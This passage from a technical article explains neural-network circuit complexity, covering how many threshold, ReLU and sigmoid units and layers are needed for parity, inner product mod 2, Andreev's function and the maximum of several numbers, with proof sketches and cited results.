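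A network that may be wrong on 1% of inputs needs far fewer units, and Kane and Williams prove that the number is proportional to √n. With 10,000 random bits, for example, the number of 1s is between 4,871 and 5,129 more than 99% of the time. The 258 counting units for that range are enough if the output unit's bias makes it output 1 when they are all off.

More layers also reduce the number of units for exact parity in networks with skip connections. For 100 bits, with s again the number of 1s:

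- One hidden layer needs 50 units in this construction. They test s ≥ 2, s ≥ 4, …, s ≥ 100. The output unit subtracts twice their total from s, which leaves 0 or 1.
- Two hidden layers need 13. Eight units test s ≥ 12, 24, …, 96, and subtracting 12 times their total from s leaves a remainder r between 0 and 11. Five more units test r ≥ 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the output unit subtracts twice their total from r.
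- Six hidden layers need one unit each. They find the binary digits of s from the top, testing whether s is at least 64, whether what remains is at least 32, and so on down to 2. The output unit tests whether a 1 is left over.

Parity is cheap even with one hidden layer, so it cannot show an exponential saving.

### Inner product mod 2

A better candidate is the inner product mod 2. It takes n pairs of bits (xᵢ, yᵢ) and outputs 1 when the number of pairs with both bits equal to 1 is odd. A network with two hidden layers can compute it with 2n hidden units, where the first n compute the AND of each pair and the other n count the ANDs equal to 1, as above. All the weights are 1 or −1.

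One hidden layer needs exponentially many units if the weights in either layer are small. *Toward Super-Polynomial Size Lower Bounds for Depth-Two Threshold Circuits* (Chen, 2018) traces the result for small output weights to Noam Nisan, who proved it using communication complexity. A direct calculation also proves that result for hidden weights of any size.

Make a table with a row for each x and a column for each y, so it has N = 2ⁿ rows and N columns. The entry H is 1 where the function is 1 and −1 where it is 0.

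1. **Blocks of the table nearly balance.** Any two different rows agree in exactly half the columns, so the products of their entries add up to 0. If we add up any p rows, the squares of the N totals therefore sum to pN. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the entries in any block of p rows and q columns have a sum of size at most √(pqN).
2. **Each hidden unit is almost useless alone.** Sort the columns by the part of the unit's weighted sum that comes from y. In each row the unit outputs 1 on the last m columns, where m depends on the row. Cut these m columns into pieces whose sizes are different powers of 2, with the largest at the end. For each size, the rows that use the same piece form a block with it, and blocks for that size share no rows or columns. By step 1 and Cauchy–Schwarz again, their entries have a total of size at most N^(3/2). There are n + 1 possible sizes, so H sums to at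 most (n + 1)N^(3/2) in size over the inputs where the unit outputs 1.
3. **The output weights have to make up for this.** Let the output weights be whole numbers whose sizes add up to A, and choose a bias halfway between two whole numbers. The output unit's sum S then has the same sign as H and a size of at least 1/2 everywhere, so H·S adds up to at least N²/2 over the table. The hidden units contribute at most A(n + 1)N^(3/2) to this total. The bias is smaller than A in size, so it contributes at most AN.

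Therefore, A is at least 2^(n/2)/(2(n + 2)). For 100 pairs of bits, A is more than 5.5 trillion. If no output weight exceeds 1,000, the network has more than 5.5 billion hidden units, compared with 200 in the network with two hidden layers.

For small hidden weights, the proof uses the rank of the table. A hidden unit's output depends on x only through a weighted sum that takes few values, so the table of its outputs has low rank. Jürgen Forster proved that any table whose entries have the same signs as H has rank at least 2^(n/2). The output unit takes a weighted sum of the hidden units' tables, so reaching that rank requires exponentially many hidden units, even with unlimited output weights.

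*UPP^cc is Not Closed Under Intersection* (2026) gives another example that separates one hidden layer from two when hidden weights are small. One hidden layer can compute the paper's function with polynomially many units, each computing the AND of at most two bits. But it needs at least 2^(c√n) units, for some constant c > 0, to compute the AND of two copies of that function. With a second hidden layer, two units can each compute one copy from the first layer's outputs, and the output unit can compute the AND.

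### Large weights

The limits on the weights in these results matter, because some functions need large weights. Suppose a unit with whole-number weights receives two binary numbers x and y and outputs 1 when x ≥ y and 0 otherwise. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the weights on the 2ⁱ digits of x and y. The unit must output 1 for x = 2ᵏ and y = 2ᵏ − 1, and 0 when the two numbers are swapped. Subtracting the two resulting inequalities shows that aₖ − bₖ is greater than the sum of aᵢ − bᵢ over all i < k. Since the weights are whole numbers, it follows by induction that aₖ − bₖ is at least 2ᵏ. For 64-bit numbers, the difference for the top digit is at least 2⁶³, so at least one weight has size 2⁶² or more.

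Håstad proved in 1994 that some threshold functions of n inputs need weights as large as 2^(cn log n), for some constant c > 0. Weights of about this size are always enough for 0/1 inputs.

An extra layer can replace large weights. Chen notes that two hidden layers of majority units, which have small weights, can simulate any network with one hidden layer and arbitrary weights, using at most polynomially more units.

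### Lower bounds with weights of any size

With large weights allowed in both layers, nobody has proved that any specific function, such as the inner product, needs exponentially many units in one hidden layer. The counting argument shows that such functions exist but does not give an example. The lower bounds proved so far for specific functions are small powers of n.

Kane and Williams proved the first bound that grows faster than n. Their bound is for Andreev's function, which can be computed in linear time. Half of the function's n input bits form a table, and the other half are divided into about log₂ n groups. The parities of the groups form an address, and the function outputs the table's bit at that address. For example, if the table is 0110 and the groups are 10 and 11, the parities are 1 and 0, so the address is 10 and the output is the table's third bit, 1.

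One hidden layer needs at least about n^1.5 units for this function, ignoring logarithmic factors, and about n³ are enough. Two hidden layers need only a number proportional to n. The proof has three steps:

1. Fix all but one of the bits in each group at random. This fixes the output of most hidden units, whatever their weights. A majority unit with 10,000 inputs, 10 of them free, stays undecided only if the fixed 1s and 0s differ in number by at most 10. The chance of that is about 9%. In general, the chance is at most proportional to the number of free bits divided by √n.
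2. Fill the table with a hard function of the remaining log₂ n or so free bits. By the counting argument, some such function needs about n hidden units, ignoring logarithmic factors.
3. Only about one unit in √n survives the first step, and the survivors must still compute the hard function. The original network therefore had about n · √n units.

In 2016 Suguru Tamaki, and separately Josh Alman, Timothy Chan and Ryan Williams, raised the exponent to 2 − ε for every ε > 0. Their hard functions belong to E^NP, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time 2^(O(n)) given instant answers to questions in NP. In March 2026, Chen, Tal and Wang raised the exponent to 2.5 − ε in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits*, again for functions in E^NP.

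These proofs use an approach that Williams introduced. If an algorithm can estimate how often the XOR of two networks of a given size outputs 1, and does so slightly faster than trying all 2ⁿ inputs, then some function in E^NP has no network of that size. The 2016 algorithms could handle networks of just under n² units. The new algorithm leaves a few inputs free and considers every setting of the others. Most settings leave fewer than n² of the n^(2.5−ε) units undecided, so the earlier technique applies. There are far too many settings to treat separately, but n^(10 log n) polynomials cover them all, and the algorithm looks up the right one for each setting.

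No one has proved that any function in E^NP needs more than polynomially many units in one hidden layer. The same question is open for NEXP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have proofs that a computer can check in exponential time. Chen showed that slightly faster algorithms for some basic geometry problems, such as finding the two points that are farthest apart, would settle the question for NEXP. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* (November 2026) cites no stronger bound than Chen, Tal and Wang's.

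### ReLU pieces multiply with depth

Along a straight line, a threshold network's output changes at most once for each first-layer unit, however many layers follow. A ReLU network's output is made of linear pieces, and each layer can cut every piece from the layer before. On one piece, each unit's weighted sum in the next layer is linear and crosses zero at most once, so a layer of w units cuts the piece into at most w + 1. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove in *Expressivity Saturation* that the number of pieces along a line is at most the product of w + 1 over all the layers.

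Repeated folding shows how quickly the pieces can multiply. The function

t(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − 1/2)

rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1/2 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying t ten times takes 20 ReLU units in ten hidden layers and gives a sawtooth with 512 teeth. The points where it is at least 1/2 form 512 separate intervals, with 1,024 endpoints.

| Hidden layers | ReLU units needed, at least | Threshold units needed, at least |
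|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 62 | 1,024 |
| 5 | 15 | 1,024 |
| 10 | 10 | 1,024 |

The sawtooth also computes parity. If s of n bits are 1 and n is at most 2ᵐ, then applying t to s/2ᵐ m times gives 1 for odd s and 0 for even s. For example, with four bits and s = 3, applying t twice takes 0.75 to 0.5 and then to 1. A network with 14 ReLU units in seven hidden layers and no skip connections can compute the parity of 100 bits this way.

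The same effect occurs with more inputs. *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models* (2026) restates Guido Montúfar's bound, by which a network with n inputs and L hidden layers of width w can have on the order of (w/n)^((L−1)n) · wⁿ linear pieces. For two inputs and three layers of ten units, this is 62,500, ignoring constants, while ten threshold units make at most 56 cells.

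Trained networks may use few of these pieces. Qi and colleagues trained ReLU networks on randomly labelled points and found that adding points sharply reduced the number of pieces. In the hardest cases, the networks also failed to form useful decision boundaries.

On 0/1 inputs, ReLU networks are at least as powerful as threshold networks. If z is a whole number, ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z) is 1 for z ≥ 0 and 0 for z < 0, so two ReLU units can replace one threshold unit with whole-number weights. Krishnan and Mossel (2026), in *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, therefore point out that proving a specific yes/no function needs more than a fixed number of ReLU layers, when the widths and the lengths of the weights are polynomial, would also settle a long-standing open problem about threshold networks.

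Adding layers provably saves units for some functions when a ReLU network must output exact numbers. One such function takes n bits x₁, …, xₙ and multiplies together the square root of the i-th prime for every i with xᵢ = 1. For three bits, its eight values are 1, √2, √3, √5, √6, √10, √15 and √30. A ReLU network of constant width and depth n + 1 computes it exactly. Any ReLU network of width w and depth d that does so must have w^d at least proportional to 2ⁿ.

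The proof counts paths through the network. Each output is a sum of products of weights along some of the paths, and there are about w^d paths. No value of the function is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so 2ⁿ values need at least 2ⁿ paths. The result holds only for exact arithmetic, since a constant number of threshold layers with polynomially many units can compute the same values to any polynomial number of digits.

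### How many ReLU layers exact functions need

ReLU networks compute continuous functions made of finitely many linear pieces. Every such function of n inputs is a sum of terms, each plus or minus the maximum of n + 1 linear functions with constants. The depth needed for all of them is therefore the depth needed for the maximum. One hidden layer can find the larger of two numbers, because

max(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(−x₁) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

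A network can find the maximum of n numbers with log₂ n hidden layers, rounded up, by comparing them in pairs, as in a knockout tournament. Hertrich, Basu and colleagues conjectured that no network could do it with fewer layers. In 2025 Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues disproved this by showing that two hidden layers are enough for five numbers. In July 2026 *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra* extended this result to 12 numbers with a computer search.

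In October 2026, Brunck, Hertrich and colleagues proved in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* that two hidden layers are enough to compute the maximum of any number of inputs. Earlier work had shown that one is not enough for three inputs, so two is optimal. Their networks add up terms of the form max(ℓ, m₁ + m₂ + …), where ℓ is linear and each m is the larger of two linear functions. The first hidden layer computes the m's and the second computes the outer maximum. A suitable sum of these terms equals the maximum of n numbers plus functions that reduce to maxima of fewer numbers, which the proof handles by induction.

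Using fewer layers can require far more units. Zimmermann (2026), in *Two Hidden Layers Suffice*, gives an explicit network for the maximum of N numbers. For N = 8, its two hidden layers have 37 and 496,868,850 units, while the knockout network has 21 units in three hidden layers. Much smaller networks with two hidden layers may exist. Safran (2026), in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks*, proves only that at a fixed depth the width must grow faster than linearly with the number of inputs.

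The two-layer networks also need fractional weights. Haase, Hertrich and Loho proved that the knockout depth is optimal for networks with whole-number weights. *Integral Multipliers and Arithmetic Obstructions for Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Maxima* (Cheng, 2026) shows that two hidden layers with whole-number weights can compute twice the maximum of six numbers, but not the maximum itself. For seven numbers, the smallest multiplier that works is either 2 or 6.

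### Sigmoid units need fewer connections for parity

A sigmoid unit outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is its weighted sum, so its output varies smoothly between 0 and 1. *New Gate, Weight and Wire Complexity Bounds for Sigmoid Neural Networks* proves that two hidden layers of sigmoid units can compute the parity of n inputs using weights of polynomial size and a number of connections proportional to n. Threshold networks of any fixed depth need at least n^(1+α) connections, for some α > 0 that depends on the depth.

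The difference arises because one sigmoid unit can pass on the number of 1s, while one threshold unit passes on a single bit. For n = 100, a network can work as follows:

1. One first-layer unit receives all 100 bits with weight 1/100. Its output takes a different value for each possible number of 1s.
2. Each of 100 second-layer units receives only this value. Unit j compares it with a level halfway between the values for j − 1 and j ones. With a weight of 6,100, the unit's output is within 1/400 of 0 or 1.
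3. The output unit adds the 100 results with alternating signs, as in the threshold construction. The total is within 1/4 of the correct 0 or 1, so a threshold at 0.5 gives the parity.

This takes 300 connections, compared with 10,100 in the counting network of threshold units. The saving depends on the second hidden layer, because sigmoid networks with one hidden layer and polynomial weights need about n² connections for parity, ignoring logarithmic factors.
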